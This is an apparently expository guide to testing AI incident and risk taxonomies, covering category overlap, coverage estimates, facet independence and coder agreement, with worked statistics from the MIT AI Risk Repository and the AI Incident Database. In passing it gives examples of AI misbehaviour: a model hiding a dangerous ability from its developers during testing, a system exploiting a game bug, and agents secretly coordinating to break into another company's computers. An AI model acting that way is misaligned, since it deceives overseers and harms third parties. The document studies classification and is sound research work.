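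The study's most prominent statistic, a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), compares two rankings of the risks, one from a survey of about 29 practitioners and one from the incident counts. Readers may mistake it for a measure of agreement between coders, which is a common use of kappa. But the practitioners could rank the risks quite differently from the incident data even if every coder agreed on every label.

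Overlap between categories affects the incident ranking in that comparison. Misinformation came second in the incident ranking and thirteenth in the practitioners' ranking. Some of the incidents counted as misinformation could equally have been labeled weaponized abuse or cross-modal bypass, so its high position depends partly on which label the models assigned. Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts for measured precision, but they acknowledge that this can't correct for ambiguity that human reviewers also struggled to resolve.

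### Taxonomies that allow overlap

Some designers don't want exclusive categories. Abercrombie and colleagues expect one incident to involve several harms, and they let annotators list as many as they find. They also deliberately keep related harms separate, such as "personal health deterioration", which concerns individuals, and "damage to public health", which concerns communities. Both labels apply when a system makes enough people ill. Slattery and colleagues also state that their domains are not mutually exclusive.

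A Jaccard overlap above zero is not a good reason to fail a taxonomy that allows several labels per incident, because real incidents often involve several harms and recording all of them loses less information. Overlap measures are still useful for testing whether each label in such a taxonomy adds information. It would be no surprise if nearly every case labelled as damage to public health were also labelled as personal health deterioration. But if nearly every case of personal health deterioration also had the public health label, the coders would probably not be distinguishing harm to one person from harm to a population.

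The reply stops working once someone uses the same categories but allows only one label per item. Slattery and colleagues did this with the risks in their repository, and the AI Incident Database does something similar with incidents. Its *MIT* page lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and 76 under privacy and security. Almendralejo counts only towards the 283, and the page doesn't show how many other misuse cases also involved privacy. The counts therefore don't establish that misuse is nearly four times as common.

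A tie-breaking rule can even decide which category has the most cases. Jiao and colleagues allowed one harm to individuals and one harm to the wider population per incident. For the girls in Almendralejo, they chose "Representation, Dignity & Social Identity" over "Psychological", reasoning that the harm lay in how the images depicted the girls to others. The rule is sensible, and they explain it. Across all their incidents, the dignity category had 475 cases, 316 of them sexualisation, and the psychological category had 409. If the rule had assigned the sexualisation cases to the psychological category, that category would have led by 725 to 159.

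Multi-label coding takes longer, the category percentages add up to more than 100, and cautious coders may tick everything that seems remotely relevant. Some users need one label per case, for instance to send each report to one team. They can have coders record every label that applies and then use a written rule to mark one as primary. Anyone who disagrees with the rule can recount the cases without coding them again.

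## Testing whether the categories cover everything

Since adding "Other" makes any taxonomy exhaustive on paper, the useful test is how many cases end up there and why.

### Why coders choose "Other"

A taxonomy has a gap when a coder understands what happened in an incident but no category fits it. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. A harm taxonomy that listed only injury, property damage and financial loss would have no category for this case.

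In other cases the coder has too little information about the incident. If a newspaper reports only that a hospital's AI system "caused problems", the right category may well be on the list, but the coder can't tell which one it is. The coder needs a more detailed report rather than more categories.

Coders may label a case "Other" for reasons besides a missing category. The case may be out of scope, like a data leak in which AI played no part, and should then be left out of the count. Or it may fit two categories when the codebook allows only one label, which is a problem of overlap, not coverage. A single "Other" label hides these differences, so a codebook should give coders a separate label for each reason.

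A low count under "Other" doesn't always mean the categories cover everything, because coders can also put cases that don't fit elsewhere into a broad category. Slattery and colleagues, for example, describe the MIT subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" as the broad set of risks from an AI system failing to fulfil its intended purpose. A coder who doesn't know where to put a malfunction can nearly always put it there. A coverage test should therefore also include reading a sample of cases from the broadest categories.

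### What the MIT figures show

Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 of their 1,725 entries (86%) with the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 (87%) with the Domain Taxonomy. These percentages don't measure coverage, because an entry can go uncoded for reasons other than a missing category. Of the 245 entries without causal codes, 136 lacked the necessary information and 87 didn't fit the team's definition of risk. The other 22 may include entries too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions".

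The 87 entries that weren't risks shouldn't count for or against the taxonomy. The team coded 90% of the other 1,638 entries, and most of the rest lacked information. The team doesn't give "no category fits" as a reason for leaving anything out, but one would expect that because it revised its categories until every relevant risk had a place.

The coded risks also include many that ended up under "Other". The published percentages for the named answers show how many:

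| Facet | Named answers | Left for "Other" | Approximate number of the 1,480 risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38% | 20% | 300 |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% | 440 |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% | 370 |

Elsewhere in the paper the figure for entity is 21%, and the difference is probably rounding. The three groups overlap, so we can't add up their shares. But Slattery and colleagues also give the share of risks with each combination of answers. The combinations without any "Other" add up to about half of the coded risks, so the other half have "Other" on at least one facet, and 8% have it on all three. Only about 40% of the original 1,725 entries have a named answer on every facet.

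These figures don't show why the coders chose "Other", because the team merged the possible reasons into that one answer. In an early draft, each facet had separate answers for "both" and "unclear". The coders later proposed separating risks with an ambiguous cause from risks that neither people nor AI had caused (one document mentioned aliens). The team then cut every facet to three answers for simplicity, using "Other" for everything else.

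The breakdown by subdomain suggests why some risks are classified as "Other". For "exposure to toxic content", 64% of the risks have "Other" for intent, probably because many documents say that a model may produce hate speech without saying whether anyone wanted it to. For "environmental harm", 46% have "Other" for timing, probably because both training and running a model use electricity, which causes harm before and after deployment. If the documents were more detailed, many of the toxic-content risks would fit a named category, but the environmental ones would still need a "both" option.

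### Why "8 of 24" does not measure coverage

Slattery and colleagues report that the frameworks they reviewed cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average (their supplement gives 8 as the median), with a range of 1 to 20. They conclude that existing taxonomies are generally partial, which is probably true. But the comparison is circular, because the team built the list of 24 by pooling the same frameworks, and a pooled list will nearly always be longer than the lists that went into it.

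The comparison also can't detect a risk that every document missed. Such a risk won't be among the 24 subdomains, so no framework is marked down for omitting it. The search excluded documents in languages other than English and frameworks limited to a single sector, so a risk that only medical specialists discuss, for example, could be missing from both the subdomains and the frameworks compared with them.

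The scores also depend on how finely the MIT team divided each topic. A 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues deals entirely with multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. It scores 1 out of 24 because the MIT list has one subdomain for that topic. If the team had given conflict, collusion and miscoordination between AI systems a subdomain each, the report would have scored 3 out of 26. The MIT taxonomy itself would score 24 out of 24 no matter how many real risks it left out.

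The history of the Domain Taxonomy is somewhat better evidence. The team coded its first 777 risks in three rounds. The first 100 led the team to add a domain for system safety and capability, and the next 100 led it to restore a category for AI welfare, among other changes. After the last 577, the team only wrote new definitions and split one subdomain into two. The collection has since more than doubled, and the team seems to have added just one subdomain, for multi-agent risks.

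That pattern suggests that the list already covered nearly everything that documents of this kind contain. But it isn't a clean test, because a single reviewer coded each risk and had to pick the most relevant category, and the team didn't report how well the later risks fitted.

### Running a held-out test

A fairer test uses cases that played no part in building the taxonomy:

1. Freeze the categories and the codebook, and record the date.
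2. Draw a random sample of incidents that the designers haven't used, and remove duplicates.
3. Have coders give each incident a category or one of the reasons for not doing so.
4. Divide the number of incidents that fit no category by the number that coders had enough information to classify, and report the result with a confidence interval.

Suppose coders review 250 incidents and find that 20 are out of scope, 30 have too little information, 14 fit no category and 186 fit one. That leaves 200 incidents that are in scope and have enough information to classify. Of these, 14 fit no category, so the residual rate is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. If coders had only a single "Other" label, 64 of the 250 incidents would land there, or 26%, and the taxonomy would look poor.

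The 30 unclear incidents still matter, because the missing facts might have shown that they didn't fit either. If none of them fitted a category, the rate would be 44/230 = 19%. If they all did, it would be 14/230 = 6%. A report should give both figures, particularly when the unclear cases outnumber the misfits, as they do here.

A taxonomy can be incomplete even if its residual rate in a sample is zero. If a random sample of n incidents contains no misfits, the true residual rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 200 incidents without a misfit are consistent with a rate of up to about 1.5%.

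Coders can also make the rate look too low by forcing cases into categories that don't fit, as the base classifier in the OWASP study did with incidents that belonged under no entry. To check for this, a second person can read some of the incidents that were coded as fitting a category and judge whether a stranger would learn anything important about what happened from the label.

Popchanovska and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on their taxonomy of responses to AI incidents. They applied the taxonomy to 50 articles that they hadn't used to build it, and its categories were sufficient to describe the responses in those articles. But the team had searched for terms such as "hallucinations" and "ChatGPT" and chosen the 50 from about 200 candidates, and several of the incidents were also in the databases used to build the taxonomy. They call the result supportive rather than conclusive,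 which seems right. Even if the categories were sufficient for all 50 articles in a random sample, they might not be for as many as about 6% of articles overall.

### What real incidents added to a list of mitigations

In the main part of that study, Popchanovska and colleagues started with the MIT AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy and compared it with what happened after real incidents. The taxonomy sorts measures for reducing AI risk into 23 subcategories. Its designers derived it from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks.

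The researchers collected 9,705 records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, each with one news article. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the actions that companies, courts and others had reportedly taken in response, then drafted groups for them. The researchers compared these draft groups with the 23 existing subcategories and added nine subcategories for actions that didn't match. The model then gave each of 6,893 records up to five labels from the extended list.

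Of the 23,994 label assignments, 9,629 (40%) went to the nine new subcategories. In the abstract of the study's first version, the researchers call these "previously unseen mitigation patterns" and report a 67% increase in coverage. That percentage appears to be the ratio of the 9,629 new labels to the 14,365 old ones, so it reflects how often the model used the labels. The number of subcategories grew by only 39%, from 23 to 32. In the revised version, the researchers say the label shares don't measure an expansion of the taxonomy.

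Some of the 9,629 labels represent responses that the old list would have covered. "Incident investigation" and "training and supportive measures" account for 3,222 of the labels, and the researchers describe both as finer divisions of existing subcategories. A coder with the old list could probably have filed many of these responses under "incident response and recovery" or "testing and auditing".

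The evidence of a gap is much stronger for actions by outsiders. Labels for courts, law enforcement and regulators appear on 34% to 45% of the records, depending on the database, and the old list had no separate category for their actions. It listed things an organisation can plan to do about its own systems. Whether this gap counts as a failure depends on the list's scope. A company planning its own safeguards may not need a category for being sued, but a researcher studying what follows AI incidents does.

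The model assigned 288 labels for denial, which covers responses such as refusing to act or rejecting responsibility. These responses don't reduce risk, so they didn't meet the old taxonomy's definition of a mitigation. The researchers included them by changing the taxonomy to classify responses instead of mitigations.

Of the 6,893 records, 67 (about 1%) were labeled only "Other". This low share is limited evidence that the categories cover everything, because the new categories came from these same records and a record was left out of the count if even one other label seemed to apply. Some of those labels fit poorly. In one record, a company's AI executive answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you", and staff removed an engineer from the hall. The model labeled this as denial, although the researchers say that neither action was a meaningful response to an AI incident.

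The extraction step also mixed up two reasons for leaving records out. The model was told to return "No mitigation taken" both when an article didn't describe an AI incident and when it reported no response, and it gave that answer for 2,803 records. Articles that don't describe an AI incident are out of scope, but the lack of a response to an incident is a finding about what companies do. A cleaner test would have separated the two groups, kept the original 23 subcategories unchanged, and counted the responses that fit none of them.

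### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen yet

A held-out test can only find gaps that show up in the sample. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a forest survey missed, and two of their methods can be applied to incidents.

Both need open coding, in which coders describe the type of each incident in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The coders then merge descriptions that mean the same thing. Suppose they do this for 200 incidents and end up with 40 types, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice.

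The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next incident will be of a new type:

Chance of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ incidents = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

To see why this works, suppose you set aside one of the 200 incidents at random and look for its type among the other 199. You would fail to find it for 12 of the 200 incidents. If the next incident comes from the same source, it should have about the same chance, 6%, of being a new type. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) applies the same idea to species and shows that the estimate needs no assumptions about how common each species is.

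I. J. Good published the method in 1953 but gave most of the credit to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it worked, but Good later forgot the details.

The 6% is a rough figure. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of incidents. With 200 incidents, the typical error in the worst case is about 5.5 percentage points. Halving that error would take 800 incidents.

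The second estimate, Chao1, concerns the number of types. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes Chao's approach as using the ratio between types seen once and types seen twice. If many types have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the sample is still turning up rarities and has probably missed others. The formula is:

Total types ≥ types seen + (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice)

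In the example this gives 40 + 144/12 = 52, so we would expect at least 12 unseen types. Together with the Good-Turing figure, this suggests that the missing types are rare, because 12 types sharing a 6% chance would each account for about one incident in 200 on average. They could still be important, because neither estimate measures how much harm an incident does.

The results depend on what coders count as a type, and careful coders may draw distinctions that are too fine. Biologists have this problem to a lesser degree. Suppose a reviewer merges six of the 12 types seen once into types that already have three or more incidents. There are now 34 types, with six seen once and six seen twice. The chance of a new type falls to 3%, and Chao1 falls from 52 to 37, even though the incidents are the same. The coders should therefore settle how specific a type must be before they start counting.

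A new type also isn't necessarily a problem for an existing taxonomy. "Delivery robot hits bus shelter" may be new to the sample but still fit under "property damage". To connect the two tests, the analyst can count how many of the 12 types seen once fit no category in the frozen list. If there are three, the chance that the next incident is of a new type that fits no category is about 3/200, or 1.5%.

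### Why news reports are not a random sample

Both estimates assume that the incidents are independent random draws from the same source. Databases built from news reports break this assumption in several ways.

Some harms are much more likely than others to become news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, write that incident databases capture only a fraction of AI harms, overrepresenting acute, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresenting chronic and diffuse ones. A robotaxi crash happens at one place and time, in front of witnesses. If a hiring program slightly lowers the scores of thousands of older applicants, there may be no event to report, and most of the applicants will never know. A taxonomy with no category for that kind of harm could still pass a held-out test on news reports.

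Incidents in the news aren't independent either. After one striking case, reporters look for others like it, and database editors may search back through old coverage, as Atherton did for Kosovo. Types that would have appeared once then appear several times, so both estimates are too low.

Duplicates have the same effect. Popchanovska and colleagues didn't remove duplicate records of incidents that appeared in more than one database, which matters little for their purposes but would matter a lot here. If 4 of the 12 types seen once had a duplicate record, 8 types would still appear once and 10 would appear twice. The estimated chance of a new type would fall from 6% to 4%, and the Chao1 estimate would fall from 52 to about 43.

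One incident record can represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found 12 matching records for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. A few records covered many people, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. So a type of harm that appears in one record may be rare or may affect thousands of people.

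The bias can also change which categories seem to be missing. Lawsuits and fines are public, while companies usually keep engineering fixes to themselves. In the mitigation study, 37% of labels from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC fell into the new subcategories, compared with 42% from the OECD monitor, mainly because its articles reported more legal and regulatory action. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore describe their list as a taxonomy of publicly documented responses.

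Official reports might eventually provide a better sample, but the EU, Californian and New York rules that Mengesha and colleagues reviewed don't require authorities to publish the incident reports they receive. For now, a tester can sample randomly from one database and limit the conclusion to that database. The tester could then defend the claim that about 6% of the next incidents in the database will be of a new type, but not the claim that 94% of AI harms have been found. Repeating the test on a database that collects cases differently, or on non-English reports alone, also helps.

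### Coverage over time

Even a random sample can only represent the period it comes from. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy based on technology that predates the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. The taxonomy's designers might have tested it properly and found almost no gaps, because the systems involved in those incidents didn't exist yet.

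Categories based on harm should stay usable for longer than categories based on technology. People could lose money or suffer injuries before transformers existed, and a coder can record those harms without knowing what kind of model was involved. But an engineer may need to know the technology, and categories that meet that need will become somewhat outdated as the technology changes.

Reporting the residual rate for each year helps, since an overall figure can hide a recent change. If 3% of 1,000 older incidents and 40% of 200 new ones fit no category, the combined rate is only about 9%. The trend may also be more reliable than the level. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are less sensitive to reporting bias as long as the bias stays roughly the same, and this should apply to residual rates too.

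Some new kinds of incident won't raise the residual rate, because coders will file them under older categories. Slattery and colleagues cite an experiment with driving models that had learned either American or Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. When the models shared a road, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all had the goal of clearing a path. Before the MIT team added its subdomain for multi-agent risks, a coder would probably have filed this under "lack of capability or robustness", even though each model might have done well among others that followed its own convention.

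Or suppose that several AI agents, each meant to work alone, find a way to exchange messages and together break into another company's computers. The older list has the categories "security vulnerabilities and attacks", "cyberattacks" and "AI pursuing its own goals", and a coder could justify choosing any of them. None would record that the agents cooperated, so someone looking for similar cases later would have trouble finding this one. Only 7% of the frameworks in the MIT review mention multi-agent risks, so many other lists probably have the same gap.

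Coders should note anything important about a case that its label leaves out, even when the label is correct. If they keep making the same note, the taxonomy may need a new category, although adding one means recoding older incidents before comparing data across years.

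## Testing whether facets are independent

When a taxonomy has several facets, coders answer several questions about each case. The extra work is worthwhile only if each answer adds information that the others don't contain.

### How a few facets replace a long list

Facets come from librarianship. Under the Dewey system, a librarian decides what a book is essentially about and assigns it to one category. According to *Faceted Classification*, Ranganathan proposed in 1933 to describe every book by five facets instead: personality (the type of thing), matter (what it is made of), energy (the activity), space, and time.

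Hjørland (2026), in *Orthogonality and Factorization*, gives the example of a book about research in India in the 1950s on curing tuberculosis of the lungs with X-rays. That subject is too narrow for its own entry in a printed list. With facets, the librarian builds a call number from separate codes for the lungs, tuberculosis, treatment, X-rays, research, India and the 1950s, and can reuse each code for other books.

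Later librarians gave up the idea that the same five facets suit every subject, but they kept strict rules about what counts as a facet. B. C. Vickery, for instance, found 13 facets useful for science and technology. *Facet analysis*, an encyclopedia article from ISKO, a society for research on classification, quotes his view that facets should be homogeneous and mutually exclusive, with each derived from a single characteristic.

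Five facets with ten answers each need only 50 terms but can describe 100,000 combinations. When a new kind of AI system appears, the designer adds one term instead of a new entry for every harm it might do. The saving depends on the facets being independent. If each answer on one facet allowed only one answer on the next, the second facet would add terms but no combinations. One of Ranganathan's canons forbids such "concomitant" characteristics, meaning ones that always go together.

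### Logical and statistical independence

Two facets are logically independent if the definitions and coding rules allow every combination of their answers. They are statistically independent if, in a set of coded cases, knowing the answer to one doesn't change the probability of any answer to the other.

Designers should aim for logical independence but need not demand statistical independence. Hjørland gives the example of nationality and spoken language, which are distinct criteria but strongly correlated in many cases. A census should still ask about both, because the correlation is a fact about people, and a hospital arranging interpreters needs to know who doesn't speak the usual language of their nationality. Similarly, if people who misuse AI nearly always do so on purpose, a correlation between "human" and "intentional" is a finding about incidents, not a fault in the taxonomy.

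Logical independence can also be partial. If a codebook forbids one combination out of nine, coders still have a choice in most cases. Hjørland describes independence in library classification as an ideal that systems approximate, and argues that it suits some subjects better than others. Some concepts can't be separated because one is part of the meaning of the other. For example, nobody can be a father without having a child.

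Coders can also create an association between facets. Suppose a newspaper reports that an airline's chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy, without mentioning intent. A coder who has just entered "AI" as the cause may then enter "unintentional", assuming that chatbots don't mean harm. That may well be right, but the coder inferred it from the previous answer, not from the report. If coders do this often, entity and intent will be associated in the data even if the two are unrelated in the incidents themselves.

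### Running the test

1. List every combination of answers and try to think of a case for each. Mark the combinations that a definition or coding rule forbids.
2. Cross-tabulate the facets, two at a time, on a sample of coded cases.
3. Calculate how strongly the answers go together, using the two measures below.
4. For each strong association, reread the definitions and some of the cases, especially those in unusually full or empty cells.
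5. Find out in what order the coders answered the questions, and what they could see when they answered.

This invented table covers 200 incidents:

| | Intentional | Unintentional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| AI | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The first measure, Cramér's V, compares these counts with the ones we would expect if the facets were statistically independent:

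Expected count = row total × column total ÷ number of cases

χ² = the sum, over all cells, of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of cases and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The expected counts are 40 intentional and 60 unintentional in each row, so every observed count differs from its expected count by 30. That gives χ² = 900/40 + 900/60 + 900/40 + 900/60 = 75, and V = √(75/200) = 0.61. A V of 0 means no association and a V of 1 means a perfect one.

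Chance can't plausibly explain a χ² of 75 in a table this size, but it can inflate V in a small sample. With 50 incidents and three answers per facet, two unrelated facets would typically have a V of nearly 0.2.

The second measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of cases with each answer

Share explained = (H before − H after) ÷ H before

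With 40% of the incidents intentional, the entropy of intent is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two answers. Among the human cases the entropy is 0.88 bits, and among the AI cases it is 0.47, an average of 0.68. Knowing the entity therefore removes about 30% of the uncertainty in intent. Someone who always guessed "unintentional" would be right for 60% of the incidents, but could be right for 80% if they knew the entity.

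V is the same in both directions, but the entropy share can differ. For example, the MIT subdomain explains 100% of the uncertainty in the domain, because every subdomain belongs to just one domain. The domain explains a much smaller share of the uncertainty in the subdomain, because most domains contain several subdomains.

### Why the numbers don't identify the cause

This table, with its V of 0.61, could come from any of the three sources. The codebook might let coders choose "AI, intentional" only if the developer has confirmed that the system was pursuing a goal. Or people may misuse AI on purpose more often than AI systems pursue harmful goals. Or coders might have filled in the intent for half of the 90 "AI, unintentional" reports because those reports didn't mention it.

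Reading the codebook shows whether a rule is responsible for the association. To check whether coders infer one answer from the other, the tester can have two people answer both questions for every incident. The tester calculates V first from one coder's entity and intent labels, then from one coder's entity labels and the other's intent labels. Random mistakes should weaken both figures about equally. So if V is 0.61 within a coder but only 0.40 between coders, something other than the incidents is probably linking each coder's answers.

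Even if the two figures match, the coders may be inferring intent, because they may share the assumption that chatbots never mean harm. It helps to give each question to a separate group and have coders copy out the passage that supports each answer. When they can't find a passage on intent, they should record intent as "not stated".

Both reviewers in the MIT AI Risk Repository's June 2026 pilot answered the three causal questions (entity, intent and timing) for ten incidents. Their answers would allow a very small version of the comparison between coders, but the published analysis pools the 30 answers, so it doesn't give results for each question.

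Combining data from different years can also create an association. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Timeline risk classification* reports that the intentional share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and so did the share attributed to people. If 20% of 100 incidents were human-caused and 20% were intentional in one year, and both figures were 80% of 100 incidents in another, the pooled incidents would have a V of 0.36 even if there were no association in either year. The tester should therefore make a separate table for each year with enough cases.

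### Entity, intent and timing in the MIT repository

Slattery and colleagues at MIT found one hidden dependence between facets while building the Causal Taxonomy. An early version included "environmental" as an answer for intent. When the team tried it out, coders used this answer only when a risk had no actor. The answer described who caused the risk, so the team moved it to that facet.

In the final version, the definitions allow all eight combinations of named answers. Even the oddest, an AI system intentionally causing a risk before deployment, is possible. For example, a model might hide a dangerous ability from its developers during testing.

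The team published the share of risks with each combination of the three facets. Adding up the figures across timing gives this table for entity and intent, in which each combination that the team left blank, for being under 2%, counts as 1%:

| | Intentional | Unintentional | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 9% | 6% |
| AI | 9% | 20% | 13% |
| Other | 4% | 5% | 13% |

Rounding brings the total to 102%. V is about 0.34, or 0.39 if the blanks count as zero, and entity explains between 10% and 14% of the uncertainty in intent. The two facets are clearly associated, but intent still adds a lot of information that entity doesn't contain.

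These figures describe how people write about risks, not how often things go wrong. A single reviewer coded each risk, so some of the association may also come from the reviewer inferring one answer from another.

The "Other" answers distort the result because a vague document tends to be vague about all three facets, which creates an association that has nothing to do with causes. If the facets were statistically independent, about 1.5% of the risks would have "Other" on all three (20% × 30% × 25%), but the actual figure is 8%. For entity and timing, V is about 0.2 with the "Other" answers and about 0.1 without them, so much of that apparent link seems to reflect how detailed the documents were.

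"Other" can also hide an association by mixing unlike cases. For entity and intent, removing it raises V from 0.34 to about 0.41, but this discards roughly 40% of the risks and leaves those that their authors described most clearly. A tester should report V both with and without "Other".

The association between facets is much stronger across the two MIT taxonomies. In the three subdomains for malicious actors and misuse, coders attributed 72% to 81% of the risks to people and marked 82% to 89% as intentional. This is mainly because malice implies intent by definition, so for most risks in that domain, the intent facet repeats information already in the domain label.

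The subdomain for false or misleading information has the opposite rule, since its definition covers systems that "inadvertently" spread falsehoods. Yet 9% of its risks are labeled "intentional". That is probably only about four risks, and they may be labeling mistakes, but a tester should always check risks in cells that the definitions seem to rule out.

### Whether "intentional" means the same for a person and an AI system

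Cramér's V groups all "intentional" risks together, whoever caused the harm. The MIT definition counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but doesn't specify whose goal or who expects the outcome. An earlier draft did separate intentions by whether they belonged to the AI system, an external actor or something else.

The definition mostly works for people. A scammer who clones someone's voice wants money and expects the victim to lose it. But suppose a company trains a system to score points in a game, and the system learns to score faster by exploiting a bug. The result could count as intentional because the system was pursuing its goal, or equally as unintentional because the developers didn't expect it.

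The guidance for coders gives an AI system that someone has programmed to deceive as its example of an intentional risk. The intention there is the programmer's, and the guidance on entity puts malicious design under "human". A coder could reasonably record the entity as human because a person designed the system to deceive, or as AI because the system does the deceiving.

In the repository, "AI, intentional" mostly refers to systems with aims or abilities of their own. It accounts for 51% of the risks in the subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals and 67% in the subdomain for dangerous capabilities. Together, they contribute roughly 7 of the 9 percentage points in the table above.

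The labels on real incidents seem to mean something else. The AI Incident Database has MIT labels for 988 incidents, of which 699 have "AI" as the entity, 281 "human" and 8 "other". The database lists 416 incidents as intentional. Even if all 289 "human" and "other" incidents were intentional, 127 incidents would still be labeled both "AI" and "intentional".

Few of the "AI, intentional" incidents can be about AI systems pursuing their own goals. That subdomain is part of a domain with 261 incidents, 253 of which are classified under lack of capability or robustness. Only 8 are left for the domain's other subdomains, so at least 119 of the "AI, intentional" incidents must be about something else. Many are probably cases where people deliberately used or designed a system to cause harm and the classifier labeled the system as the cause. An analyst who counted these incidents as evidence that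 AI systems intend harm would be wrong about most of them.

A tester could take the "AI, intentional" cases and ask, for each, whether the people responsible expected the outcome and whether the system itself was pursuing a goal that led to it. If the answers often differ, the single facet combines two different things.

The database's summary page gives only the totals for each facet. If we leave out the "Other" cases, those totals are consistent with a V from 0 to about 0.75 between entity and intent. Measuring the association therefore requires the labels on individual incidents, which readers can search on the site.

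The labelling process could itself have linked the entity and intent labels. In the tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a language model summarises the incident, identifies the harms and assigns the domain, subdomain and causal labels, including both entity and intent, in a single request. Mylius used a separate request for the severity ratings and left out the commentary from the original reports, because it had contributed to errors.

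Timing has a different problem, because 958 of the 988 incidents are post-deployment. With so little variation, it carries only about 0.2 bits of information, out of a possible 1.6 for three answers. It could be completely independent of the other facets and still be nearly useless. The low variation is mostly due to what the database collects, since a system that nobody is using yet has fewer chances to harm anyone and get into the news. In the repository, where the answers vary more, timing carries about 1.3 bits.

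### GMF and association by design

The GMF taxonomy makes no claim to independent facets. Pittaras and McGregor call its three parts "interrelated", and the workflow they propose uses each answer to help find the next:

1. The annotator reads the system's goal from the incident reports.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and sees which methods annotators assigned to them.
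3. The annotator adds relevant knowledge from technical experts.
4. From all this, the annotator infers which methods the system probably used.
5. The annotator uses those methods to look up further incidents.
6. The annotator infers the likely failure causes from the reports, the goal, the methods, the experts' knowledge and the causes assigned to earlier incidents.

In one of their examples, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The software's goal, translation, is obvious from the reports, and the annotator uses it to find earlier incidents, such as gender bias in Google Translate. With help from experts, the annotator then identifies "neural network" and "distributional learning" as methods, followed by "distributional bias" and "limited training data" as failure causes.

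Inferring an incident's cause from similar past incidents makes the cross-tabulation partly circular. Suppose annotators have assigned "limited training data" to the first five translation incidents, and the report on the sixth doesn't mention a cause. The annotator looks up the five and chooses the same label. The association then looks better supported, but the sixth label adds no evidence because it was copied from the others. The method is still sensible for diagnosing a single incident, since reporters seldom know why a system failed. Doctors also consider what usually causes a set of symptoms when they can't observe the cause directly.

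Some of the dependence in GMF is also logical, so changing the workflow wouldn't remove it. For example, the failure cause "limited training data" can't apply to a system that follows handwritten rules, because it has no training data. Librarians call a facet "differential" when its terms may depend on the answer to another facet, and GMF's facet for failure causes is partly differential.

Annotators can give an incident several goals, methods and causes, so a tester can't put whole facets into one table as in the MIT example. It is easier to take one pair of labels at a time, such as "translation" and "limited training data", and count the incidents with both, only one (counted separately for each label), or neither. The tester can then repeat the count using only labels that annotators marked as "known" and linked to a passage in that incident's own reports. An association that remains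 in the second count is much better evidence about how these systems fail. If it disappears, it may still be real, but the labels can't establish it, because the annotators assumed some of the association when they assigned the labels.

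## Measuring whether coders agree

One person can code a whole database consistently but in a way that no one else would. Testers measure inter-coder reliability by having several people label the same incidents separately and comparing their labels.

### Designing the study

The tester should first decide which coders and incidents the result should apply to. In *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, Gwet (2014) describes planning a study of nurses who judge how urgently pregnant women need care. Gwet wanted to decide which nurses and hospital units the conclusions should cover before recruiting anyone, because two volunteers who agree may not be typical of other nurses. For an AI taxonomy, the coders might represent the auditors or database editors who will use it, and the incidents might represent everything one database added in a year.

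The study then has seven steps:

1. Freeze the codebook and record its version.
2. Draw a fresh stratified sample of incidents that nobody has used to write or revise the codebook.
3. Recruit coders who didn't write the taxonomy, and train them on other incidents.
4. Give every coder the same reports and the same list of harm events.
5. Forbid discussion until everyone has finished.
6. Let coders record "cannot tell" as a separate answer.
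7. Calculate agreement from these first answers, before anyone resolves the differences.

Writing a codebook usually takes several rounds of trial coding and revision, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement*. The agreement test comes after those rounds. If the designers change a definition during the test, they need a new sample.

To stratify a sample, the tester divides the incidents into groups, for instance by year or by existing label, and draws some from each. This matters for rare categories, because if 1% of incidents involve a particular harm, a simple random sample of 100 will usually contain one of them or none. But rare categories are then more common in the sample than in the database, which changes most measures of agreement. The tester should therefore give results for each group separately, or weight each incident by the number of database incidents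 it represents.

The people who wrote a taxonomy share ideas that aren't in the codebook. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend using coders of a kind common enough to find elsewhere. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested a scheme for classifying the human factors behind aviation accidents with both air traffic controllers and specialists as coders, and found low consensus.

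Coders need to read the same reports about each incident. An incident may have ten news stories, and a coder who reads only the one with the police statement may reasonably choose a different label from the others. That disagreement would come from differences in evidence, not from how the coders understand the categories.

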